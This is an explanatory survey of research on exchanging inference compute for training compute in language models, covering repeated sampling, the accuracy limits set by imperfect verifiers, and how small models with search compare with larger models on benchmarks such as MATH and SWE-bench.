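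The Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each, so the experiment could not measure any exchange of inference compute for training compute. After 10,000 failures on a problem, the success rate is probably below about 1 in 3,300, but the results don't show how far below. Brown and colleagues suspected that Pythia's training data contained too little code. If so, more attempts would be a poor substitute for the missing training, even though they helped the same family a great deal on MATH.

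Theory also gives reason to doubt that the shift stays constant as training improves. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) analyses a simple linear model in which the exponent α can be calculated exactly. The exponent rises as the model learns from more examples, until it reaches a limit set by the difficulty of the problems. Below that limit, a better-trained model starts ahead and also gains more from each additional attempt. Halving the unsolved share takes 32 times as many attempts with an exponent of 0.2, but fewer than six times as many with an exponent of 0.4. The less-trained model would therefore fall further behind at higher coverage, and the exchange rate would get worse.

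Levi concludes that a developer should put compute into training until the exponent is near its limit, and then into attempts. Simulations and two small experiments, on image labels and school mathematics, agree with the theory. Levi varied the number of training examples, while Brown and colleagues compared models of different sizes, so Levi's result doesn't directly contradict the sideways shifts. But a shift between two model sizes may be a poor guide to the effect of training on less data.

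### AlphaCode and the claim of six orders of magnitude

Repeated sampling also produced the largest tradeoff in Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 estimates, six orders of magnitude of inference compute for three of training compute. They used published results for several sizes of AlphaCode, with no limit on how many programs it could submit for testing.

In their model of these results, coverage rises in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of inference compute and levels off only at 100%. More training compute makes the line steeper. Suppose two models start from the same point, but one gains 10 percentage points per OOM of inference compute and the other, which is better trained, gains 12.5. The weaker model needs 0.4 OOM more inference compute to reach 20% coverage and 1.6 OOM more to reach 80%. In this model, as in Levi's theory, the gap between the curves widens as coverage rises.

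| AlphaCode fit | Training compute saved | Inference compute added | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited submissions, small scale | up to 2 OOM | 3–4 OOM | 1.5–2 |
| Unlimited submissions, near-perfect accuracy | 4 OOM | 6 OOM | 1.5 |
| Unlimited submissions, overall summary | 3 OOM | 6 OOM | 2 |
| Ten submissions per problem | about 1 OOM | 1.45 OOM | about 1.45 |

The summary figure is more conservative than the fit near perfect accuracy, where the same six OOM of inference would replace four OOM of training. All the exchange rates are between 1.5 and 2 except the last, which is slightly lower. The limit on submissions mostly affects the span, because AlphaCode can submit only ten programs and has to choose among its own answers, which removes most of the benefit of further sampling.

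Villalobos and Atkinson distrusted the fit for unlimited submissions because it was a long extrapolation and Minerva had levelled off on easier problems. Later work on difficulty helps explain why that levelling-off matters. AlphaCode's results were still improving at a million samples per problem, but this shows only that some problems had success rates near one in a million. Such curves reach 100% only if no problem is effectively impossible for the model, and the Pythia results show that a whole test set can be effectively impossible for a weak model.

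### What more coverage costs

Repeated sampling from a cheap model can cost less than one attempt with an expensive model. Brown and colleagues obtained the following results on SWE-bench Lite, using the same surrounding software for every model and 2024 prices.

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
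| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

The advantage shrinks as coverage rises. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek cost about $0.12 for each issue solved. At the same price per attempt, 250 attempts per issue would cost $540 in total, and the 79 or so additional issues solved would cost about $6.70 each.

Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, used the same DeepSeek attempts to estimate how the unsolved share falls with more attempts. They left out 34 issues whose tests gave inconsistent results and found an exponent α of about 0.12. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, the exponent was 0.34. Halving the unsolved share therefore takes about eight times as many attempts on HumanEval and over 300 times as many on SWE-bench Lite. The two measurements differ in both model and task, so either could explain the gap.

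These exponents describe the unsolved share, 1 − c, while the b in the earlier law describes the logarithm of coverage. The two kinds of exponent are nearly equal when coverage is close to 100% but differ at lower coverage, which is why the same SWE-bench Lite attempts give about 0.12 for the unsolved share and 0.21 for the logarithm of coverage.

If the exponent of 0.12 held beyond 250 attempts, reducing the unsolved share from 44% to 22% would take about 80,000 attempts per issue. At DeepSeek's 2024 price, that would cost roughly $580 per issue, compared with $1.80 for 250 attempts. Prices fall over time, but the ratio between the two costs would stay the same unless the model improved.

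Meir and colleagues also studied how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many problems. Someone who works on each problem until it is solved will eventually get stuck on a very hard one. When α is below 1, as it was in both of their estimates, the average number of attempts needed per problem is infinite in theory, and the number of problems solved this way grows only in proportion to the budget raised to the power α. If α is 0.12, ten times the budget would solve only about a third more problems.

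Their alternative, Reset and Discard, attempts every problem once, removes the solved ones, and repeats with the rest. They proved that when the supply of problems is large, no other ordering of independent attempts solves more problems on average for the same budget. A failed attempt is evidence that a problem is hard, so the next attempt is more likely to succeed on a problem with fewer failures.

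They tested the method by replaying the DeepSeek attempts in different orders. Solving 5% of the issues took 95 attempts with Reset and Discard and 3,340 with the one-at-a-time method. Solving 25% took 922 and 16,165 attempts, respectively. Overall, Reset and Discard needed about 17 to 36 times fewer attempts, with the largest savings at low coverage. The savings might have been larger without the limit of 250 recorded attempts per issue, which kept the one-at-a-time method from getting stuck indefinitely.

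However, this comparison uses a particularly wasteful baseline. Brown and colleagues gave every issue the same number of attempts, and the fitted exponent suggests that stopping once an issue was solved would have saved about half of the attempts. Reset and Discard also reaches the same final coverage as the one-at-a-time method. It helps a user who wants to solve as many problems as possible from a large collection, but a user who needs one particular problem solved still needs 1/p attempts on average, whatever the order.

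## Checking answers and the limit set by imperfect checks

Coverage is useful only if a verifier can identify a correct answer. If a model is right once in 10,000 attempts, someone who collects 10,000 answers and picks one at random still has a one in 10,000 chance of being right.

A verifier can reject a correct answer or pass a wrong one. After a false rejection, the user needs more attempts to produce another correct answer. A false pass usually does more damage, because the search stops and the user gets a wrong answer.

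### Kinds of verifier

| Verifier | What it checks | Typical mistake | Cost per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Every step of a formal proof | Almost none, if the formal statement matches the question | Low |
| Test suite | What a program does with chosen inputs | Passes faulty code that the tests miss | Low, once someone has written the tests |
| Trained scoring model | How good an answer looks, judging by graded examples | Gives some wrong answers high scores | One run of the scoring model |
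| Majority vote | Which answer the attempts agree on | Picks the most common answer when it is wrong | Almost nothing beyond the attempts |
| Model judge | Whether another model finds the answer convincing | Passes plausible errors | Up to that of another answer |
| Physical experiment | What happens in the real world | Misleading results from noise or poor technique | High, in time, materials and labour |

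The automatic checks are ordered roughly from most to least reliable, though the ranking of scoring models, votes and judges varies by task. Experiments come last because of their cost. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) surveyed 20 papers that used verifiers. Only eight used a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer, and in all eight it was a proof checker for mathematics.

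Even good automatic checks reject some correct answers. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave inconsistent results, sometimes failing the benchmark's own solution. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems they could check had tests that failed at least one solution listed as correct. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that a widely used grading program for GSM8K marks many correct answers wrong because it only recognizes answers written as "The answer is" followed by a number.

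### Why votes and scores stop improving

Brown and colleagues measured the gap between producing a correct answer and choosing it. They tried three ways of picking one of their 10,000 answers to each problem in GSM8K and MATH, the two benchmarks without automatic checks. They used a majority vote, the highest score from a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), and a vote weighted by those scores.

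For Llama 3 8B Instruct on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000, a hundredfold increase in inference compute. Over the same range, the best of the three methods improved only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

Voting stops improving accuracy because more attempts don't change which answer the model is most likely to give. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that, with enough attempts, voting succeeds only on problems where the model's most common answer is correct. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote over thousands of attempts is almost certain to be wrong, which makes it less accurate than a single attempt.

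Picking the highest-scoring answer has a different limit. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that as attempts increase, accuracy approaches the share of correct answers among those with the highest scores. If the reward model gives a few wrong answers the highest scores, a larger sample will contain more of them.

### The ceiling set by false passes

Test suites and judges accept or reject each answer separately, so a user can keep sampling until something passes. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct and f the chance that a wrong attempt passes. If correct attempts always pass, each attempt has three possible outcomes:

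- It is correct and passes, with probability p.
- It is wrong and passes, with probability (1 − p)f.
- It is wrong and fails, with probability q = (1 − p)(1 − f), and the user tries again.

The search ends with a correct answer if the first attempt is correct, or if the first fails and the second is correct, and so on. The total probability is p + pq + pq² + …, which equals p/(1 − q). Since 1 − q is the chance that an attempt passes, this gives

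accuracy = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

This is the share of passing answers that are correct. It doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so no inference budget can raise accuracy above it.

| Chance that an attempt is correct (p) | f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 30% | 81% | 98% | 99.8% |

With the same check, which passes 1% of wrong answers, a model that is right 1% of the time reaches about 50% accuracy, and one that is right 30% of the time reaches about 98%. When p is small, a tenfold drop in p requires about a tenfold drop in f to keep the same accuracy. For example, matching a stronger model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt requires f to be at most 0.25% when p = 1%, and at most 0.025% when p = 0.1%. Replacing training compute with more attempts therefore also requires a stricter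 check.

An imperfect check makes little difference when there are few attempts. With p and f both at 1%, ten attempts give a correct final answer 9% of the time, compared with 10% for a perfect check. A hundred attempts give 44% compared with 63%, and a thousand give 50% compared with almost 100%.

The formula assumes that correct attempts always pass. If they pass only with probability t, the ceiling becomes tp / (tp + (1 − p)f). With p and f at 1% and t at 50%, the ceiling falls from 50% to 34%. If f is zero, false rejections don't lower the ceiling, but the user needs 1/t times as many attempts.

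The formula also applies to individual problems. In the previous section's invented test set of five groups, coverage reached 75% after 10,000 attempts. With a check that passes 1% of wrong answers, the ceilings for the five groups average about 30%, and a few hundred attempts nearly reach that average. Later attempts add coverage mostly on very hard problems, where nearly every answer that passes the check is wrong.

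### When only a few answers can have the final check

A reliable check may be impractical to run on every answer. The user can filter the answers with an easier check and send only a few to the reliable one. Villalobos and Atkinson found that when AlphaCode was limited to ten submissions per problem, extra inference compute could replace only about 1 OOM of training compute, and doing so took 1.45 OOM more inference compute.

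The ceiling formula shows why such a limit matters. Suppose the filter passes 1% of wrong programs. If the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, half of the programs that pass are correct, and ten submissions will almost certainly include a correct one. If the model succeeds only once in 100,000 attempts, only about one passing program in 1,000 is correct, and ten submissions have about a 1% chance of success. The same arithmetic applies to someone who can run only ten laboratory experiments.

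### Stroebl and colleagues' experiments

HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems, have only a few tests per problem. The later versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the larger test sets to decide whether a program was correct. They studied models ranging from small open-weight ones to GPT-4o, and collected at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval and at least 50 on MBPP.

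One problem is to return the positive numbers in a list. A program written by CodeGen-6B, an older open-weight model, returned them but cut off any digits after the decimal point. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Models with lower accuracy on a single attempt had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. The relation was nearly linear across several model families. For some weaker models, the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so these models could not match GPT-4o by sampling, however many attempts they made.

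Much of the effect came from problems whose tests were poor. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the tests were correct.

Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models understand the problems less well and write fragile code. But the ceiling formula predicts lower accuracy for weaker models even if every model's wrong programs pass equally often. Iyengar found that wrong programs from stronger models actually pass more often. On HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that passed (f) rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, to 31% for GPT-4o.

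The two results are compatible because the papers use "false positive rate" for different things. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass. A stronger model's wrong programs are more likely to pass, but it writes fewer of them, so a smaller share of its passing programs can be wrong. If Vicuna-7B were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90%, their ceilings would be about 88% and 97%.

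### Why the best number of attempts can be small

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong answer does harm, as a hidden bug might. They assigned a value of 1 to a correct program that passed the check, and a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 to a wrong one that passed. If nothing passed, the result was worth 0. For each HumanEval problem, they shuffled the 200 programs 1,000 times and averaged the results.

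Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when they treated compute as free. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to try at all. When the penalty was low, the best number was much higher for Code Llama and Cohere's Command models than for Llama 3.1 70B, and the researchers could not explain why.

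Their mathematical model shows why later attempts are worth less. For Llama 3.1 8B, it treats 58% of the problems as easy, with an 87% success rate, and 42% as hard, with a 13% success rate. A wrong program has a 25% chance of passing. The table shows how often each attempt ends the search.

| Attempt | Ends with a correct program | Ends with a wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
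| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |

By the third attempt, most of the easy problems already have an accepted program. The remaining problems are mostly hard ones, where a program that passes the check is more likely to be wrong than right. If the harm from a wrong answer equals the benefit of a correct one, it is best to stop after two attempts.

### Where these limits do not apply

Accuracy has a ceiling whenever wrong answers can pass the check, but the best number of attempts is small only if a wrong answer is worse than no answer. If a wrong answer is no worse, Iyengar's version of the formula shows that raising the limit on attempts never makes sampling until something passes less accurate, though accuracy does stop improving.

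Neither limit applies to a proof checker that passes only valid proofs. Both limits matter less if the user soon finds out that an answer is wrong and can go back for another. Using the answer is then a further check, and the main questions are how bad each failure is and how many the user can tolerate.

Combining several checks can also raise the ceiling if their mistakes are independent. Two such checks that each pass 1% of wrong answers would together pass 0.01%, raising the ceiling for a model with p = 1% from 50% to 99%. Checks that tend to pass the same wrong answers help much less.

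Stroebl and colleagues claim that weaker models cannot match a "sufficiently strong" one by sampling. For any imperfect check, there is an accuracy that a given weak model cannot reach, but whether any real model exceeds it depends on the task and the check. Their evidence comes from short Python problems, human-written tests and models available by 2024, so it doesn't show where the limit is for current models or longer tasks.

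Some of the coverage figures that Brown and colleagues report may be too high. On SWE-bench Lite and CodeContests, they used the same tests to accept programs and to grade them, so a wrong program that passed counted as a success. Their formal proof results don't have this problem.

### Model-written tests, judges and trained verifiers

Users often have no ready-made tests and must ask a model to write them. *Verification Trap* (2026) examines this for programming prompts that contain a false premise. A selector used model-written tests to choose among 64 programs. On HumanEval+, it chose a wrong program when a correct one was available just as often with 30 tests as with 5. On MBPP, using 30 tests instead of 5 lowered that rate by only about 2.6 percentage points. More tests probably add little when they repeat the same misunderstanding.

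Model judges can share mistakes too. Iyengar analysed eight judges' verdicts on answers by Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). On MATH-500, a judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of correct answers but also 50.7% of wrong ones. Taking the majority of nine such verdicts raised these rates to 95.5% and 53.4%, so it was no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so asking again mostly repeated the error.

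The same method worked better on GPQA. With 64 answers to choose from, collecting nine verdicts per answer instead of one raised final accuracy by 4.8 percentage points. But judging also takes inference compute. Iyengar counted each verdict as using the same compute as one more answer, and by that measure nine verdicts per answer was never the best use of a fixed budget on either benchmark.

Trained verifiers have improved greatly on some tasks. Weaver, a 2025 system, combines the outputs of many judges and reward models into one score. On MATH-500, choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86% to 93% accuracy, depending on the number of answers, compared with about 81% using judges. On GPQA, it gave only about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge's verdict. A verifier that works well for mathematics may therefore work poorly for science questions.

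How strict a check should be also depends on the number of attempts. Iyengar studied a model that estimates whether a proposed software fix is correct, using problems from SWE-bench Verified, a human-reviewed subset of SWE-bench. With one attempt, rejecting fixes that scored below 0.5 reduced the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some rejected fixes were correct. With four or more attempts, a fairly strict threshold was worthwhile.

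Verifiers help most when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) applies this to models that search the web for obscure facts. Once a model proposes an answer, a verifier can check whether it fits the question without repeating the whole search. The open-weight model GLM-4.5 reached 42% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult search questions, when a verifier was used to choose among eight answers.

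### Land's search system

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles where the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that led the benchmark's verified leaderboard in early February 2026, with a score of 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think passed it within days, with 84.6%.

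Land's system generated up to 29 solutions per puzzle with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. It produced some from text, some from images and some by writing code, so that they would not all contain the same mistakes. Three GPT-5.2 judges then read all the solutions and their reasoning together and ranked the best two. The system combined their rankings to choose its two permitted guesses.

The system stopped early if the first eight solutions largely agreed. This happened on 37 of the 167 test grids in the public set, and the system got 36 of them right. Agreement was a good check on these easier puzzles, but the most common answer was often wrong on harder ones. In one case, twelve solutions gave the same wrong answer, eight gave another wrong answer, and only one was correct. The judges included the correct one in their guesses.

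In the public set, 144 grids had at least one correct solution. The system got 128 right, including one where the judges combined parts of several wrong solutions. The judges got seven more grids right than a majority vote would have, but missed a correct solution on 17. Land found that some of these 17 contained a new element that the examples didn't explain, such as walls that block flowing water. The judges had only the same examples, and tended to prefer the more common interpretation.

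These gains came from adding inference compute to some of the strongest models available, so they don't show that a weak model could make the same gains. GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9% at its highest reasoning setting and cost $1.90 per puzzle. Land's system scored 20 percentage points higher at about 20 times the cost, though failed requests to the model's servers probably added to that cost.

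## A smaller model with more inference against a larger model

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can use most of it to train a large model, or can train a smaller one and keep the rest for inference. Brown and colleagues compared models at equal inference FLOP but didn't count training compute. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) counted both in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, and asked whether a small model with extra inference could beat a model about 14 times its size that answers each question once.

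### Search and revision on MATH

Snell and colleagues tested PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, on 500 test questions from MATH. They chose mathematics because they expected extra inference to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and the difficulty lies in reasoning from it. They tried two methods and fine-tuned the model for each, because models of the time were poor at both without special training.

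The first method was search guided by a process reward model, a verifier that scores each step of a solution. To train it, Snell and colleagues sampled 16 solutions per question, continued each solution 16 times from every step, and recorded how often the continuations reached the right answer. The score therefore estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that step, much like AlphaGo Zero's value estimate.

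The main search technique was beam search. With a budget of 16 and a beam width of 4, the model writes 16 possible first steps. The search keeps the four highest-scoring steps, and the model writes four continuations of each, which makes 16 again. This repeats until the solutions are complete.

Beam search beat choosing among complete answers when the budget was small, but often fell behind as the budget grew towards 256. At larger budgets it exploited errors in the scores, producing repetitive steps with little content or solutions only one or two steps long. More beam search lowered accuracy on easy questions. It helped on fairly hard questions, but no method made much progress on the hardest fifth.

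The second method was revision. Snell and colleagues trained the model on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a correct one, so that it would learn to correct earlier mistakes. Accuracy rose gradually over a chain of revisions, even beyond the four in the training data. However, the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision, so they used a vote or a verifier to choose from the whole chain. A single long chain worked best on easy questions, while several chains started separately were better for harder ones.

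Choosing the best settings for each level of difficulty gave about the same accuracy as ordinary sampling while using as little as a quarter of the compute. But Snell and colleagues judged each question's difficulty by sampling 2,048 answers to it, eight times their largest search budget, and they left those samples out of the compute totals. A user with one new question would need a way to judge its difficulty that uses much less compute.

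### Matching the total compute

Suppose the smaller model has N parameters, the larger model has M times as many, and both train on the same text. By the usual approximations, training the smaller model takes 6ND_pretrain FLOP, where D_pretrain is the number of training tokens. Answering every question once takes 2ND_inference FLOP, where D_inference is the total number of tokens it generates over all questions. The larger model takes M times as much compute for both training and inference.

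Now let the smaller model generate m times as many tokens. The totals are equal when

6ND_pretrain + 2mND_inference = M(6ND_pretrain + 2ND_inference)

Dividing by 2ND_inference and rearranging gives

m = M + 3(D_pretrain / D_inference)(M − 1)

The first term is the compute saved because the smaller model uses less per token. The second is the training compute saved divided by the number of questions, so it shrinks as that number grows.

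Snell and colleagues tested three ratios of inference tokens to pretraining tokens. The table uses M = 14. Its last column gives what the exchange rate would be if the smaller model matched the larger one at that budget, so the true rate was lower wherever the smaller model did better.

| Inference tokens per pretraining token | Extra tokens for the smaller model (m) | Inference FLOP compared with the larger model | Exchange rate in FLOP at a tie |
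|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times | 18 times | 1.1 |
| 0.79 | 63 times | 4.5 times | 0.6 |
| 22 | 16 times | 1.1 times | 0.05 |

Snell and colleagues found that giving the smaller model extra inference generally worked better on easy and medium questions, and when the ratio of inference tokens to pretraining tokens was low. The larger model generally did better on hard questions and when that ratio was high. They concluded that inference and pretraining compute are not exchangeable one for one.

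These results slightly favour the smaller model because Snell and colleagues measured inference budgets in sampled answers, which leaves out the compute for scoring them. Their verifiers came from the same base model, so running one on every token would roughly double the smaller model's inference compute and raise each rate in the table by about 0.3.

"Hard" here means hard for the smaller model, since Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five equal groups by that model's success rate. The groups would be different for another model. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, point out that Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, succeeds more than 80% of the time on 76% of a similar set of questions, so most of its five groups would be easy. The finding therefore concerns questions near or beyond a particular model's limit, and that limit rises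 as small models improve.

Even the lowest ratio in the table, 0.16, is heavy use for one person. For a model trained on a trillion tokens, it means 160 billion tokens of answers. Someone who needs 10 million tokens has a ratio of 0.00001, and the formula would then allow the smaller model almost four million times as many tokens per question as the larger model. Total compute sets no practical limit for such a user. The smaller model's performance then depends on whether more inference still helps, and on the hardest fifth of questions it hardly did.

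### A 3-billion-parameter model against one with 405 billion

Liu and colleagues reported a much larger gap in model size. They compared small open-weight models that used sampling and search, guided by process reward models, with larger models that wrote out a single chain of reasoning. They tested the models on MATH-500, a 500-question subset of MATH, and AIME24, the 30 questions of a harder American competition from 2024.

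| Model | Method | MATH-500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Search, 512 answers | 72.2% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Search | 75.6% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | One answer | 71.4% | 23.3% |

The 3B model outscored the 405B model on both tests with 135 times fewer parameters, although its lead on AIME24 was only two questions. The 1B model scored higher than the 405B model only on MATH-500. Liu and colleagues estimated that pretraining took 1.62 × 10^23 FLOP for the 3B model and 3.65 × 10^25 for the 405B model, or 225 times as much. They also calculated that the 3B model used less inference compute, 3.07 × 10^17 FLOP against 4.25 × 10^17.

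However, a separate process reward model scored the 3B model's outputs. The reward models in the study had between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, so the largest was 24 times the size of the 3B model. Liu and colleagues don't specify which one they used for the result in the table, and their compute comparison doesn't include the reward model.

By the 2N rule, 3.07 × 10^17 FLOP is enough for the 3B model to generate about 51 million tokens. If the total covers all of MATH-500, that is about 100,000 tokens per question, compared with about 1,000 for the 405B model. The next table adds an estimate of the missing compute, which assumes that a scoring model reads each of those tokens once.

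| Scoring model | Total inference compute | Compared with the 405B model | Exchange rate in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 3.1 × 10^17 FLOP | 0.7 times | −0.06 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP | 1.1 times | 0.01 |
| 7 billion parameters | 1.0 × 10^18 FLOP | 2.4 times | 0.2 |
| 72 billion parameters | 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP | 18 times | 0.5 |

With any scoring model, the smaller system no longer uses less inference compute than the larger model. The exchange rate still stays well below 1, meaning that the smaller system saves far more training compute than it adds in inference. Its pretraining total should also include the compute used to train the scoring model.

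Qwen2.5-7B was also more accurate with a larger scoring model. It reached 88.0% on MATH-500 and 33.3% on AIME24 with a 7B scoring model, and 91.0% and 36.7% with a 72B one. A poorly matched scoring model could make search less accurate than a majority vote, and search could use almost twice as many tokens with one scoring model as with another of the same size.

The rate is also low because Llama-3.1-405B was weak for its training compute, at least on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.8% with one answer and no search, higher than the 405B model's 71.4%. Differences in how the two families learned mathematics can therefore matter more than a large difference in training compute. An exchange rate between models from different families reflects those differences as well as the effect of inference.

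In the study's other headline result, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, scored 83.3% on AIME24 with search, compared with 79.8% for a single answer from DeepSeek-R1. This comparison needs more correction than the first because the small model was trained on 800,000 reasoning samples generated by R1, so its pretraining compute doesn't account for all of its ability.

The published compute figures for R1 also appear to count all 671 billion of its parameters, although R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that runs only about 37 billion of them on each token. Counting only active parameters reduces R1's pretraining compute from 79 times the small model's to about 4 times. Liu and colleagues calculated that the small model used a fifth as much inference compute as R1, but by this count it used about 3.7 times as much, excluding any compute used for scoring.

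### Few parameters and little training are different things

Snell and colleagues held the training data constant, so their smaller model also had about a fourteenth of the training compute. In practice, developers usually overtrain small models. The following table applies the 6ND formula to four small models. The token counts for the first three come from Roberts and colleagues, and the last is calculated from Liu and colleagues' FLOP figure. The final column shows how large a model the same training compute would produce under the 20-to-1 rule.

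| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Size under the 20-to-1 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2 trillion | 290 | 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 26 billion |
| Gemma-7B | 6 trillion | 860 | 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 46 billion |
| Gemma 2-9B | 8 trillion | 890 | 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 60 billion |
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 9 trillion | 3,000 | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 37 billion |

Llama-3.2-3B has less than half as many parameters as Llama-2-7B but took nearly twice as much compute to train. When it does well with search, that training is part of the reason. A 3B model trained under the 20-to-1 rule would take 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP, about 150 times less. Liu and colleagues did not test such a model.

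Roberts and colleagues, whose advice to train smaller models on more data appeared in the first section, worked out how far a developer should go in this direction. They extended Hoffmann and colleagues' law with a term for the number of attempts, k:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

L is the average of −log(pass@k) over the questions, so it falls as coverage rises. A fixed inference budget C allows k = C/2N attempts, so the last term becomes G(2N/C)^γ, which grows with model size. A larger model does better on each attempt but can make fewer attempts, and the best size balances the two effects.

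Their second version predicts coverage directly. It assumes that success rates on individual questions follow a Beta distribution, whose shape it estimates from the model's predicted loss. Both versions favour small, heavily trained models, and the second does so even more strongly.

The two versions make different predictions for unlimited attempts. In the first, the last term can shrink only from G to zero, so more attempts can make up for at most G of extra loss from a smaller model or less data. In the second, coverage always approaches 100% as attempts increase, so a weaker model can match any score below 100% with enough attempts. Roberts and colleagues did not test the limit. The two versions' agreement on the best model size therefore does not show how far extra inference can replace training compute.

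To check their predictions, they fitted both versions to 85 existing models and trained 21 new ones on much more data per parameter. For the new models, the first version was off by 2.8% on average and the second by 8.4%, and both predicted somewhat better results than the models achieved. They then compared the best of the new models with the best conventional ones, each trained with 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP and given the same inference budget per token.

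On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters reached 49.9% coverage and one with 455 million reached 27.3%. By the formulas, the smaller model trained on about 115 billion tokens and had 27 attempts, while the larger trained on about 9 billion and had two. The small, heavily trained models scored higher on all eight tasks, although on three of them neither group reached 2%. They also scored higher on the three tasks that Roberts and colleagues used for further fine-tuning. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the best small model reached 56.1% after one type of fine-tuning, and the best conventional model reached 29.0%.

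The smaller and larger models in these comparisons had the same training compute, so the experiment doesn't show extra inference replacing any of it. It shows that training a smaller model for longer is a better use of a given amount of training compute when the developer expects many attempts per question and has a perfect way to recognise a correct answer. A developer short of training compute could still benefit, because the smaller model will get more from a later increase in inference. But a 3B model that matches a much larger one did not necessarily take little compute to train.

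### When the larger model may also try more than once

Snell et al. and Liu et al. gave the smaller model many attempts at each question and the larger model one. This can be fair for a developer deciding what to train with a fixed total compute budget, because in the matching formula, training the larger model and answering each question once uses the whole budget. But once the larger model has been trained, its users can use more inference compute too. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) argues for evaluating the model and its inference method together, since accuracy figures are hard to compare if researchers don't specify the method.

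Liu and colleagues' own results show how much the choice of comparison matters. They ran every size of Qwen2.5 in three ways on MATH-500.

| Qwen2.5 model | One answer | Majority vote | Best search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 31.6% | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| 1.5B | 54.4% | 68.4% | 85.6% |
| 7B | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% |
| 72B | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% |

The 1.5B model with search beats the 72B model with one answer, despite having 1/48 as many parameters. When both use search, the 1.5B model is 6.2 percentage points behind, and no smaller model in the table beats the 72B model. But search narrows the gaps. The 0.5B model trails the 72B model by 52 points when each gives one answer and by 15 when both use search. The 7B model is only four questions behind when both use search.

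Part of this narrowing may come from a shared ceiling. All the Qwen2.5 models from 7B to 72B finished between 90.6% and 91.8% with search, and the 7B model's score came from answers chosen by a 72B scoring model. A scoring model of that size can improve a small model's results a lot, but it helps a model of its own size less. The remaining questions may also be too hard for the scoring model to judge. Because all the models score about 91% on this benchmark, it can't show how far apart they would be on harder problems.

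On AIME24, where there is more room to improve, search did not make up for weaker training. Qwen2.5-7B reached 36.7% using search with the 72B scoring model, while the version trained on R1's reasoning scored 63.3% with a single answer. The two had scored almost the same on MATH-500.

Brown and colleagues found that the smaller of two models in the same family needed a roughly constant multiple of the larger model's attempts to reach a given score. If that ratio holds, the smaller model can still reach any score that the larger one gets with one attempt, but it cannot close the gap if the larger model's inference compute also keeps increasing.

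The right comparison depends on the question. A single answer from the larger model can be a reasonable target for someone who wants to reach a fixed level of performance, even if the larger model could do better with more inference. But if the aim is to keep up with the best systems available, both models need to be equally free to use more inference.

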